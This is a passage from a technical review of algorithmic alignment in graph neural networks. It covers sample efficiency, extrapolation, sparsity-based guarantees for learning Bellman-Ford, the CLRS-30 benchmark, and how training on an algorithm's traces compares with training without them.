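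In the easiest task, each example contained 25 treasures, each with a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100. The network had to give the difference between the highest and lowest values. After 50,000 training examples, Deep Sets reached 96% accuracy and the MLP 9%. With 25 random values, the most common difference is 97, and a network that always gave that answer would also be right about 9% of the time. The MLP had apparently memorised its training set and learned nothing that helped on new examples. When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value, so that the MLP only had to learn a subtraction, its accuracy was perfect.

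Algorithmic alignment explains this, but another, simpler explanation is that Deep Sets gives the same answer whatever order the treasures are in, whereas an MLP has to learn that order doesn't matter. The MLP doesn't have to learn this if the treasures are sorted first.

The next task separates the two explanations better, because Deep Sets and GNNs both ignore the order of their inputs. The networks trained on 60,000 examples to name the colours of the two treasures farthest apart. The GNNs scored above 90% and Deep Sets scored 21%. Always naming the same two different colours would score about 6%, so Deep Sets had learned a little.

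Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the distance between two objects can't be a sum of one number for each object. If the distance between $x$ and $y$ were $f(x) + f(y)$, then $f(x) + f(x)$ would be zero, because the distance from any object to itself is zero. So $f$ would be zero everywhere, and all objects would be at distance zero from one another. Deep Sets adds up its objects before comparing them, so its second MLP would have to learn the whole loop over pairs.

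The third task was a shortest-path problem in the form of a game. A trainer starts at level 0 and has to defeat a particular monster out of ten. The trainer can fight only stronger monsters, and each fight adds the distance travelled multiplied by the difference in level to a total that should be as low as possible. Going straight to a level-4 monster 8 squares away gives a total of 32, but stopping halfway to defeat a level-2 monster gives 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16. The networks saw locations and levels but not the rule for calculating the total, so they had to learn that as well.

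Only GNNs with at least four rounds generalised well. With 200,000 training examples, those with four rounds reached 94% accuracy and those with seven reached 95%. Xu and colleagues' most direct evidence about sample efficiency comes from varying the size of the training set. Doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round GNN's accuracy by 23% and that of Deep Sets by 0.2%. The result for this one doubling doesn't show how many examples Deep Sets would need to catch up, or whether it ever would.

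Li and Littman (2021), in *Towards Sample Efficient Agents through Algorithmic Alignment*, found a similar gap on value iteration, a relative of Bellman-Ford that handles moves with uncertain results. Their networks had to rank a square in a slippery grid world by its long-run value. On 8 × 8 grids, a GNN did well with fewer training examples than an MLP, and the MLP was much less accurate. Li and Littman present this as support for the theorem, but they trained on final rankings alone, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the result is evidence that the pattern extends beyond the theorem's conditions. They compared the GNN only with a plain MLP, so the result doesn't show how much of the GNN's structure mattered.

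### Why the GNN failed at subset sum

For the hardest task, the networks received six whole numbers between −200 and 200 and had to decide whether some of them add up to zero. Xu and colleagues built a network, Neural Exhaustive Search, that runs through all 63 possible subsets, processes each with the same learned modules, and takes the maximum result. It therefore has to learn little more than how to tell whether a single subset adds up to zero. After 40,000 training examples it reached 98% accuracy, and the other networks, including GNNs, did much worse.

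The result fits the theory, but the reason given for the GNN's failure needs correcting. Subset sum is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Xu and colleagues write that dynamic programming can't solve such problems, and conclude that GNNs can't learn them efficiently.

A well-known dynamic programme solves subset sum by keeping a list of the sums reachable so far. With 3, 5 and −8, the list is 3 after the first number and 3, 5 and 8 after the second. The third adds −8, −5, −3 and 0, so a subset sums to 0 and the answer is yes. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers but exponentially with their number of digits, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the problem's NP-hardness. For the six numbers in the experiment, every sum lies between −1,200 and 1,200, so a table with 2,401 entries is enough.

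A better explanation is that the GNN had one node per number and no natural place to store this table. *KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) gave a GNN one node for each possible sum and trained it on the steps of the dynamic programme. A second GNN then used the finished table to pick the subset. On problems with 16 numbers and a target of 16, this pair found the correct subset every time, while a baseline trained only on final answers did so 35% of the time. *KNARsack* changed both the layout and the labels, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that NP-hardness alone doesn't prevent a GNN from learning the task when the numbers are small.

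Neural Exhaustive Search performs well because its designers built an exhaustive search over subsets into it. With 30 numbers, it would have to process more than a billion subsets. An architecture can therefore be well aligned and need few examples but still be far too slow to use.

### Does more data remove the advantage?

Xu and colleagues didn't test transformers, which can in principle make up for their lack of built-in graph structure with more training. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer of 60 million weights with three kinds of GNN on random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the transformer and the best GNN after 1,000 and 100,000 training examples.

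| Task | GNN, 1,000 | GNN, 100,000 | Transformer, 1,000 | Transformer, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a node's neighbours | 99.4 | 99.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 |
| Is there a cycle? | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Are two nodes connected? | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Length of the shortest path | 66.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 97.1 |

With 1,000 examples, the GNN outperformed the transformer on every task, most clearly on counting neighbours, which takes a single round of message passing. With 100,000, the transformer overtook it on connectivity and shortest paths. (Sanford and colleagues write that the GNN stayed ahead on shortest paths with larger training sets, but the transformer is ahead in their own figures.) So the GNN's built-in structure helped most when data were scarce.

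The shortest-path results fit the theory poorly. Bellman-Ford is the standard example of an algorithm that suits GNNs, yet a hundredfold increase in data raised the GNN's score by only six points, so a shortage of examples can't have been the main problem. Sanford and colleagues note that GNNs move information between distant nodes inefficiently, but this seems an unlikely cause in graphs with at most 20 nodes and about five neighbours per node, where few paths are long. Too few rounds of message passing, an unsuitable way of combining messages, or trouble in training could all explain the result. Another GNN's score on finding cycles fell from 98.8% to 83.2% when its training set grew a hundredfold, which suggests trouble in training. On counting neighbours, the two weaker GNNs scored below 40% at both training-set sizes, so message passing doesn't guarantee an advantage even on a local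 task.

Earlier training on other data can also make up for missing structure. Sanford and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion weights on only 1,000 graph examples, and it scored 92.8% on shortest paths and 98.4% on connectivity, but only 68.8% on counting neighbours. The model had already trained on a huge amount of text, so these results don't show that it is sample-efficient in the theorem's sense.

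The kind of extra data matters as well as the amount. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned which nodes are connected in grid-shaped graphs, and larger grids helped because they supplied more training pairs. Graphs made of many separate chains remained hard. Extra nodes helped with these graphs when they lengthened the existing chains, because this produced more examples of connected pairs.

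GNNs and standard transformers differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of which nodes are connected. *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings* (2026) comes closer by comparing transformers whose attention follows the graph's edges with transformers whose attention links all nodes. On two large real-world networks, the edge-restricted version came close to its full accuracy even when trained on the smallest samples of the graph, while the unrestricted version needed much larger samples. These weren't algorithmic tasks, so the result supports the general value of built-in structure more than the claim about matching an algorithm's steps.

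A network that needs fewer examples isn't always faster to train. Joshi, who described transformers as GNNs on fully connected graphs, argues that transformers are winning a "hardware lottery" because modern chips handle their dense matrix operations much more efficiently than a GNN's scattered messages. A program can generate as many shortest-path problems as needed, so a less aligned network that runs faster may be the better choice for such a task. But this depends on graph size. In the comparison of graph transformers, the edge-restricted version trained up to 100 times faster, and its advantage grew with the size of the graphs.

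## When does alignment let a network handle larger or unfamiliar inputs?

A low alignment value $M$ gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the training data.

*Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) shows why a network can learn quickly and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The network sees two pictures, each of a single object, and must decide whether the second object ranks below, equal to or above the first in an attribute such as size or brightness. A large MLP could learn to reduce each picture to one number and compare the numbers, or it could turn each picture into a code and look up the answer for that pair of codes in a stored table. Both methods take few examples to learn, but the table has no entries for objects outside the training range.

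Brightness had ten levels in the experiment, but the training pictures used only the lowest six. A lookup table covering every pair of those six levels needs only 36 entries, and the 60,000 training pairs are more than enough to fill it. The table is always right on new pictures from the same range, so sample complexity can't show whether a network has learned the table or a real comparison.

The experiment compared a plain MLP with a network that has the comparison built in: it projects each object onto a single number and works from the difference. Both trained on the lower part of an attribute's range and took their test on the upper part. The built-in comparison raised accuracy from 78% to 98% for brightness, from 80% to 94% for size and from 66% to 79% for horizontal position. How quickly each network learned within the training range was a poor guide to its accuracy outside it. (The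 part that processes the images had already trained, without labels, on the full dataset, so this was a test of comparing and not of seeing.)

The paper addresses this problem by redefining sample complexity so that training examples come from a truncated range and the network has to succeed on the full range. This measures the right thing but doesn't explain much, because finding the value requires running the experiment, and the result depends on which attribute the experimenter truncates and by how much.

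In another of the paper's experiments, networks learned to find the largest number in a set. They were trained on numbers from 0 to 100 and tested on numbers from 100 to 200. Deep Sets had a mean squared error of 73 when it averaged its objects and 0.5 when it took their maximum.

### Why MLPs continue in straight lines

Xu, Zhang and colleagues explained why one operation can matter so much in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), the follow-up to the original paper on alignment. They studied MLPs that use the ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such an MLP computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training can fit a curve closely by placing many creases where there are data, but outside the data the function soon becomes a straight line.

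Suppose an MLP learns $x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. The curve's slope at 1 is 2, so extending it from there in a straight line gives $2x - 1$. At $x = 5$ the line is at 9, but the right answer is 25.

Xu and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks. If $f$ is the trained network and $v$ is any direction away from the origin, then for every step $h > 0$

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

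The slope $\beta_v$ is constant, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps, a setting known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Ordinary networks behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained MLPs under more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, picked 5,000 random directions for each, and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction just outside the training range. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation.

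MLPs failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots, but they extrapolated linear functions well when the training data was varied enough. If the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, a two-layer network provably converges to the correct linear function as the number of examples grows. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training, or when one input was always 0.1, which gave the network no way to learn that input's effect.

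Strictly speaking, this guarantee doesn't apply to shortest paths, because distances and edge weights are never negative and so no training set can cover every direction. The missing directions may not matter, though, since the test inputs are never negative either.

### Linear algorithmic alignment

The original definition of alignment lets a module learn any function that is easy to learn, including a nonlinear one. For extrapolation, Xu and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, *linear algorithmic alignment*. A network with $m$ modules meets this condition for a target function $f$ if there are $m$ linear functions that make the network compute $f$ when they replace the modules. The architecture or the input must therefore already contain every nonlinear operation. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that, when the condition holds, there is a training set from which gradient descent learns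 $f$ to any desired accuracy, even outside the training range.

A GNN that takes the minimum over neighbours meets this condition for Bellman-Ford, because its message module only has to learn $d_u + w_{uv}$, which is linear. A GNN that adds its messages doesn't, because its modules would have to learn exponentials such as $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is a candidate distance, to recover a minimum from the sum. An MLP can learn this curve for candidates between 0 and 5. If its output then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at 5, it gives −0.027 for a candidate of 10, when the true value is 0.00005. The longest candidates should contribute almost nothing to the sum, but on the straight line their contributions grow in size with distance.

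The experiments supported this reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with weights up to 10. GNNs with a built-in minimum extrapolated well, while GNNs that summed did not. The choice mattered much less on test graphs like the training graphs, so the difference could easily have gone unnoticed in a test of sample efficiency. Veličković, Ying and colleagues had already found in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) that GNNs imitated classical graph algorithms best when they took a maximum.

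The test graphs were larger but did not require more rounds of computation, because every path from source to target had at most three edges and the GNNs had three rounds. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about algorithms that must run for more rounds than they did in training.

The training graphs mattered too. Errors on shortest paths were highest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs and lowest in between. One likely reason is that a tree, the sparsest kind of connected graph, has only one route between any two nodes, so a network trained on trees never has to choose between routes.

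Xu and colleagues proved which training sets work for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Their GNN adds up messages at each node and takes a maximum over nodes at the end. In the neural tangent kernel regime, it learns the task exactly, for graphs of any size, if the training graphs differ enough in their highest and lowest neighbour counts and in how many nodes have them. A training set of only rings fails this condition. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, so a network that always outputs 2 makes no errors on that training set. If the GNN takes a sum at the end instead of a maximum, it provably extrapolates badly.

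The nonlinear step can also go into the input. Xu and colleagues had GNNs predict how three bodies move under gravity, which depends nonlinearly on distance. Given the raw positions, the GNNs extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They did better when each edge carried the masses and positions already combined as in the law of gravity. This added no information, but it did the hardest part of the calculation in advance. Linear alignment always requires somebody to know which nonlinear operations the task needs, or to search for them.

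### Eight small graphs that force a Bellman-Ford step

Linear alignment implies that a good training set exists, without identifying it. Nerem and colleagues found one for Bellman-Ford and proved that a network which fits it well must work on every graph. Their argument is easiest to follow for a GNN with one round and five adjustable numbers:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

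Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $x_u$ is the old distance of node $u$, and $h_v$ is the new distance of node $v$. As before, a node counts among its own neighbours, with an edge of weight 0 to itself. If $r$ is positive and neither ReLU cuts anything off, $r$ can move inside the minimum:

$$h_v = \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \big(rp\,x_u + rq\,w_{uv} + rb_1 + b_2\big)$$

This is the Bellman-Ford update exactly when $rp = 1$, $rq = 1$ and $rb_1 + b_2 = 0$. Many settings satisfy these conditions. For example, with $p = q = 2$, $r = 1/2$ and no biases, the network doubles every distance and then halves the result.

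Eight training graphs are enough to force the conditions. Four of them have a source, one other node, and an edge of weight $a$ between them, where $a$ is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The other node starts at a large number $\beta$ that stands for infinity, and its correct new distance is $a$. If the minimum picks the node's own old value, the output is the same in all four graphs, so it can be right in only one. If the inner ReLU outputs zero for the route from the source, the output is again a constant, which can be right in only one more. That leaves at least two graphs in which

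$$a = rq\,a + (rb_1 + b_2)$$

A straight line through two such points, say (2, 2) and (4, 4), has slope 1 and intercept 0, so $rq = 1$ and $rb_1 + b_2 = 0$.

The other four graphs have a second edge, of weight 0, and start with the middle node already at distance $a$. The end node has to copy that distance, and the same argument gives $rp = 1$. The graphs also rule out negative values of $r$ and $b_1$. If $r$ were negative, the minimum would always be the value from $\beta$, and a negative $b_1$ would raise the source's own distance above 0.

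A network with no error on these eight graphs therefore carries out a correct Bellman-Ford step on any graph. If every training output is within $\epsilon/20$ of the right value, every output on any graph differs from the right value by at most $\epsilon$ times that value, plus $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, training errors below 0.005 guarantee an output between 44.9 and 55.1 when the true distance is 50.

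### The sparsest accurate network

Five numbers leave no room for a lookup table, but a normal GNN has thousands of weights and could fit a few small graphs in countless ways. Nerem and colleagues deal with this by charging for every weight that isn't zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average absolute error} + \eta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_0$$

The symbol $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights, and $\eta$ is the price of each. Their Theorem 2.3 covers GNNs with $L$ rounds that take minimums, use MLPs of $m$ layers, and learn $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford, where $K$ is at most $L$. The training set must include a particular collection of small graphs, mostly paths of $K+1$ edges with nearly all weights set to 0. Let $N$ be the number of nodes in the training set that count towards the error. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, and

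$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2N(mL + mK + K)}$$

then on every graph, whatever its size, each output $h_v$ satisfies

$$(1 - N\epsilon)\,x_v \le h_v \le (1 + N\epsilon)\,x_v$$

where $x_v$ is the correct distance after $K$ steps. (The proof in the appendix arrives at $2N\epsilon$, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker but leaves its form unchanged.)

The proof works by counting non-zero weights. A GNN can carry out $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford with $mL + mK + K$ of them, which is ten for two steps, two rounds and two-layer MLPs. No network with fewer can be accurate on the training graphs, because each layer of the update MLPs needs at least one non-zero weight to pass anything on, and $K$ of the message MLPs must read both a distance and an edge weight. An additional non-zero weight would add $\eta$ to the loss, which is more than the permitted excess $\epsilon$, so a network whose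 loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has exactly $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights.

So few weights leave almost no freedom. The whole network reduces to rounds of the form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k w_{uv}\big)$$

and the training paths force the constants $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ to combine into the correct distances. The intermediate values are then Bellman-Ford's own, apart from a change of scale in each round. Under these conditions, accuracy on the training graphs implies faithfulness to the algorithm's steps as well as correct answers elsewhere.

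Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, because that number changes in jumps and gives no slope to follow. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1 regularisation), which also tends to push weights to zero. They trained a two-round GNN on two steps of Bellman-Ford, using the prescribed graphs and eight more paths. The 200 test graphs included small rings, random graphs and complete graphs (in which every pair of nodes has an edge) with up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

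The weights trained with the penalty also looked right. The first round multiplied distances and edge weights by the same number, and the second divided the distances by that number. In a smaller experiment with one round, training error was 0.002 both with and without the penalty, so it didn't show which network had learned the step. Test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

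Both networks had a built-in minimum, and modules that learned linear functions would have been enough for either, so linear alignment of the architecture was not sufficient on this training set. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' hypothesis, which requires only that some suitable training set exists, but it shows how much the outcome also depends on the training.

Nerem and colleagues then tested the networks on larger, sparse random graphs, in which each node has about five neighbours. They also fed each network's output back in as input twice, so a two-step network carried out six steps. The table gives the average relative errors as percentages.

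| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, with penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Two steps, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| Six steps, with penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |
| Six steps, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |

Graph size alone did little harm in a single pass, even without the penalty. The unpenalised network's error was about 2% at every size, far below its 29% on the mixed test set, which suggests that the structure of the graphs in that set caused most of the error. Repeated passes separated the two networks. On 1,000-node graphs, two more passes multiplied the unpenalised network's error by five but left the penalised network's almost unchanged.

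### How much the guarantee assumes

Much of the algorithm is present before training starts. The designers build in the minimum operation and choose training graphs that isolate one constant at a time. Choosing those graphs requires knowing the algorithm in advance, so the result is of little help in discovering an unknown one. It is better evidence that a network can learn a known algorithm reliably enough to serve as a component in a larger system, one of the uses Nerem and colleagues have in mind.

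The theorem also assumes that the network already has a low loss. Nerem and colleagues write that they establish that a network will converge to the right weights, but their proof doesn't cover convergence, and their experiments minimise a different loss from the theorem's. Even so, anyone can calculate the theorem's loss after training, and if it is low enough, the guarantee holds however the network was trained. Nerem and colleagues report that their penalised networks passed this check.

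How much the penalty helps depends on the network. When the first round passed on one number per node instead of eight, the penalty still reduced the error on 1,000-node graphs, but by less than a factor of two. The error fell from 0.031 to 0.018, and with six steps it fell from 0.037 to 0.020.

The experiments trained networks on only one or two steps. A two-step network finds the best routes that use at most two edges, and someone has to choose how many times to run it to find longer ones. The six-step test compared the outputs with the results of six rounds of Bellman-Ford rather than with the final distances, which can take more than six rounds to reach in a sparse graph of 1,000 nodes. Nerem and colleagues suggest that similar alignment might help transformers with longer sequences, but they didn't test this.

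### Which other algorithms have a guarantee?

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extended the approach beyond Bellman-Ford in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* Their general theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs, a limit on how fast the network's output can change with that distance, and a finite training set that has an example close to every possible input. It doesn't depend on finding the sparsest network.

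Suppose that between any two inputs, the target algorithm's output and the network's output each change by at most twice the distance between the inputs. Suppose also that every input is within 0.01 of a training example, and that the network's error on each training example is at most 0.01. Moving from a new input to the nearest training example changes each output by at most 0.02, so the network's error on the new input is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. To keep the network's rate of change low, training calculates an upper bound on it from the weights and adds a penalty whenever that bound exceeds the target's.

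A finite set can come close to graphs of every size because some ways of combining messages don't depend on how many there are. Suppose a node takes the minimum of candidate values between 0 and 1. If we round each candidate to the nearest tenth, at most 2,047 different sets of values are possible, however many neighbours the node has. Averages have a similar property, because they depend only on proportions. The number of rounds must stay fixed and the input numbers must stay within a bounded range, so this general guarantee covers larger graphs but not ever larger edge weights.

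The theorem covers a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps, using a minimum, and also covers PageRank, using averages. PageRank scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. It normally runs until the scores settle, but with the usual damping factor of 0.85, stopping after 29 rounds leaves an error below 0.01 on a graph of any size.

The same approach works for many other dynamic programmes once they are rewritten as shortest-path problems. The knapsack problem, for example, asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Wittig and colleagues use a graph with one node for each combination of items considered so far and weight packed so far. Skipping an item is an edge of weight 0, and taking it is an edge whose weight is minus its value, so the shortest path gives the best packing. A GNN can learn this for any weight limit, but the number of items must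 be bounded because each item takes one round. As with *KNARsack*, which has a node for every possible sum, the layout of the graph already contains much of the algorithm.

A standard GNN can't solve some tasks because it can't distinguish certain graphs. One such task is finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the lowest total weight. Take six nodes with an edge between every pair. In one graph, the edges of weight 1 form a single ring of six, and in another they form two separate triangles. All other edges have weight 10. Every node in both graphs has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 10, so a standard GNN that starts with identical nodes computes the same values for every node in both graphs. But the minimum spanning tree has a total weight of 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second, where an edge of weight 10 has to join the triangles.

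The same limit applies to shortest paths if the source node isn't marked. In Wittig and colleagues' experiments on 1,024-node graphs, the error was between 0.82 and 0.99 without a mark and below 0.004 with one. Marking a single node isn't enough for minimum spanning trees in general, but a more expressive GNN that marks each node in turn and combines the results can approximate their total weight.

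The general theorem also excludes counting a node's neighbours, but for a different reason. A GNN that adds up messages can easily express the count, but the count has no upper limit. Graphs with ever higher counts must therefore lie far apart under any suitable measure of distance, so no finite training set comes close to all of them. However, the theorem's conditions are sufficient for learning, not necessary. In Xu and colleagues' result on the largest neighbour count, a GNN that adds up its neighbours' messages learns the exact answer from a finite training set.

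The general theorem guarantees that a good training set exists, but finding one may take a lot of computation. For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues give an explicit training set with only $K+1$ path graphs for $K$ steps. They also replace the penalty's count of non-zero weights with a weighted sum of their absolute values, so training can minimise the same loss that the theorem covers. If this loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, and $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, the network's estimate of a true distance $x$ is off by at most $\epsilon(x + 1)$. However, the GNN must have exactly $K$ rounds, and both the penalty and the edge weights in the training graphs grow exponentially with $K$.

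With the specially weighted L1 penalty, the error in the two-step and three-step experiments was about 0.003 on graphs of both 64 and 1,024 nodes. An ordinary L1 penalty gave errors of 0.005 to 0.006, so the special weighting helped but wasn't essential. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without favouring zeros, gave errors of 0.013 to 0.037 and made training less stable. No one has yet proved that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss for any of these guarantees to apply.

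## Do graph networks trained on an algorithm's steps follow those steps?

The guarantees for Bellman-Ford rely on training graphs and penalties that someone has to design for each algorithm. A more general approach is to train the network on the algorithm's trace, which contains the correct intermediate states as well as the correct answer. This is the usual method in neural algorithmic reasoning, where researchers try to build networks that carry out classical algorithms.

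In the standard design, an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers for each node, a processor (usually a GNN) updates these lists repeatedly, and a decoder turns them into an answer. Each pass through the processor stands for one step of the algorithm. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes the long-term aim of training a processor to imitate the steps, then giving it a new encoder and decoder that handle raw data. For example, a shortest-path processor might then work from live traffic readings instead of the tidy list of road lengths that the textbook algorithm needs.

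### Thirty textbook algorithms

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLRS-30, a common test for the field. It covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including methods for sorting, searching, matching strings and finding paths.

The benchmark presents every input as a graph. To sort a list, the network gets one node per number and has to point each node to the next smaller number. For shortest paths, it has to point each node to the one before it on the shortest path from the start. On the earlier four-node graph, C should point to A, A to B and B to S. The score is essentially the percentage of correct pointers, and distances appear only in the trace.

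Insertion sort, for example, takes one number at a time and inserts it in order among those before it. Its trace starts at 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and goes to 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. After each pass of the processor, a decoder predicts the next of these states, and training penalises errors in both these predictions and the final answer. The predicted state then goes back into the encoder for the next pass. During training, the correct state replaces the prediction half the time, which keeps early mistakes from ruining all the later predictions.

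The traces themselves differ slightly from the textbook algorithms. Textbook insertion sort finds the right slot by checking one position after another, but a GNN can examine all the positions at once, so Veličković and colleagues left this scan out of the trace.

Their networks were trained on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes each and tested on 64-node inputs. A standard message-passing GNN averaged 96.6% on new 16-node inputs and 51.0% on 64-node inputs. On breadth-first search, which explores a graph in rings of increasing distance from the source, it still scored 99.9% at 64 nodes. But on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another, its score fell from 100% to 6.5%. A related design had the best 64-node average, 52.3%.

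Scores have risen a great deal since then. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) still trained on traces but also trained the encoder to fill in hidden parts of the current state. With the best setting for how much to hide, this raised the average score from 83.6% to 88.4%.

The highest scores come from networks trained mostly or entirely without traces. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) reached 96.6% with a network that keeps a state for every pair of nodes, and found that removing the traces improved most tasks. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) reached 97.2% with a single network for all thirty tasks and no traces. He also points out that ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from runs with traces, and that its average without them is 94.8%. These networks differ from the 2022 ones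 in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't show that traces do harm. But Veličković and colleagues' claim that traces are fundamental to progress on such tasks no longer looks right.

### Writing an algorithm into the weights

When a trained network makes mistakes, either its architecture can't carry out the algorithm or training has failed to find the right weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguished between these explanations using neural compilation, which translates a program into weights without training. If the compiled network works, the architecture can carry out the algorithm.

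They used graph attention networks, in which each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages. Their compiled Bellman-Ford stores four numbers at each node: a distance, a flag for whether the search has reached the node, its predecessor and its label. To choose a predecessor, the network adds each neighbour's distance to the edge weight, multiplies the total by a large negative constant and turns the results into attention weights. In round 2 on the four-node graph, A has candidate distances of 4 through S and 3 through B. With a constant of −10, B gets more than 99.99% of the attention split between S and B, so the weighted average is almost exactly the minimum.

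A network with about 500 weights is enough for this, but Saldyt and Kambhampati made two additions to the standard architecture. First, they let edge weights feed into the node states. Edge weights normally affect only how much attention a neighbour gets, not the content of its message, which leaves no natural place to add up distances. Second, they added a table of adjustments with one entry for every pair of nodes. The additions make compilation easier but aren't strictly necessary, and the table limits the network to graphs of one size.

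Small networks give the clearest evidence that training is at fault. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained 500-weight networks from 1,024 random starting points. Accuracy on Bellman-Ford averaged 39.0% without the additions and 74.4% with them. The best run with them reached 88.8%, although weights for an exact solution exist. Starting from the exact solution didn't always help. When they continued to train networks compiled with that solution, average accuracy fell to just over 80%, and results varied widely with the order of the training data.

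They present compiled weights for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford but not for depth-first search. The comparison therefore does not prove that this architecture can implement depth-first search, the algorithm on which training does worst.

### Accuracy with and without traces

Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained full-size networks on the three algorithms, with at least 128 runs to allow for chance differences between them. The table gives average accuracy on inputs larger than those in training, with the best run's accuracy in brackets.

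| Training | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces | 94.8% (99.7%) | 86.6% (92.2%) | 11.8% (21.0%) |
| Altered traces | 92.9% (95.6%) | – | 11.7% (20.8%) |
| No traces | 98.7% (100%) | 90.1% (91.8%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |

Saldyt and Kambhampati used altered traces to test two simple explanations for the gap between the searches. Depth-first search has longer traces because it visits one node at a time, so they rewrote breadth-first search to add one neighbour at a time too. Accuracy barely changed. Depth-first traces also contain more information, including visiting times and a stack (the list of nodes the search still has to return to). Cutting them down to predecessors and visited flags, the contents of breadth-first traces, made no difference.

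Average accuracy was higher without traces for all three algorithms, but this is not a fair comparison because the first row mixes runs with different settings. The best runs with and without traces are within half a point, so the safer conclusion is that traces made little difference.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) made a closer comparison between networks trained with and without traces of the algorithm's steps, using the same kind of processor in both. Earlier networks trained without traces also lacked the loop that decodes a state after each pass and feeds it back in. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restored the loop, but its contents were learned in training rather than specified. They also removed information about the nodes' order from tasks where the answer doesn't depend on it. Their network beat the trace-trained one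 on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of the 14 are sorting algorithms, which are the same task without traces, so counting them once gives 11 of 15.

Sorting accuracy rose from 90.7% to 98.7% with an added training objective that rewards similar internal states for lists with the same relative order, such as 5, 2, 4 and 9, 1, 3. Networks trained on the traces of the four sorting algorithms scored between 32% and 80%. The objective uses a fact about sorting but doesn't prescribe a particular method.

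Traces can still help when training uses them differently. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) observed that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many different inputs. For example, bubble sort compares two numbers at a time, and changing the others doesn't affect that comparison. They used traces to generate such inputs and trained the network to make the same prediction for all of them. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, this method scored 95.2% on heapsort, against 32.1% for ordinary training on traces. On finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another), it scored 76.8%, against 38.5% for ordinary training on traces and 66.4% for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network without traces.

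### Two measures of faithfulness

Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by checking how well each trained network predicted the algorithm's trace and by comparing its attention with that of the compiled network. On the four-node graph, a faithful Bellman-Ford network would direct A's attention to B in round 2, because the shortest candidate route comes from B.

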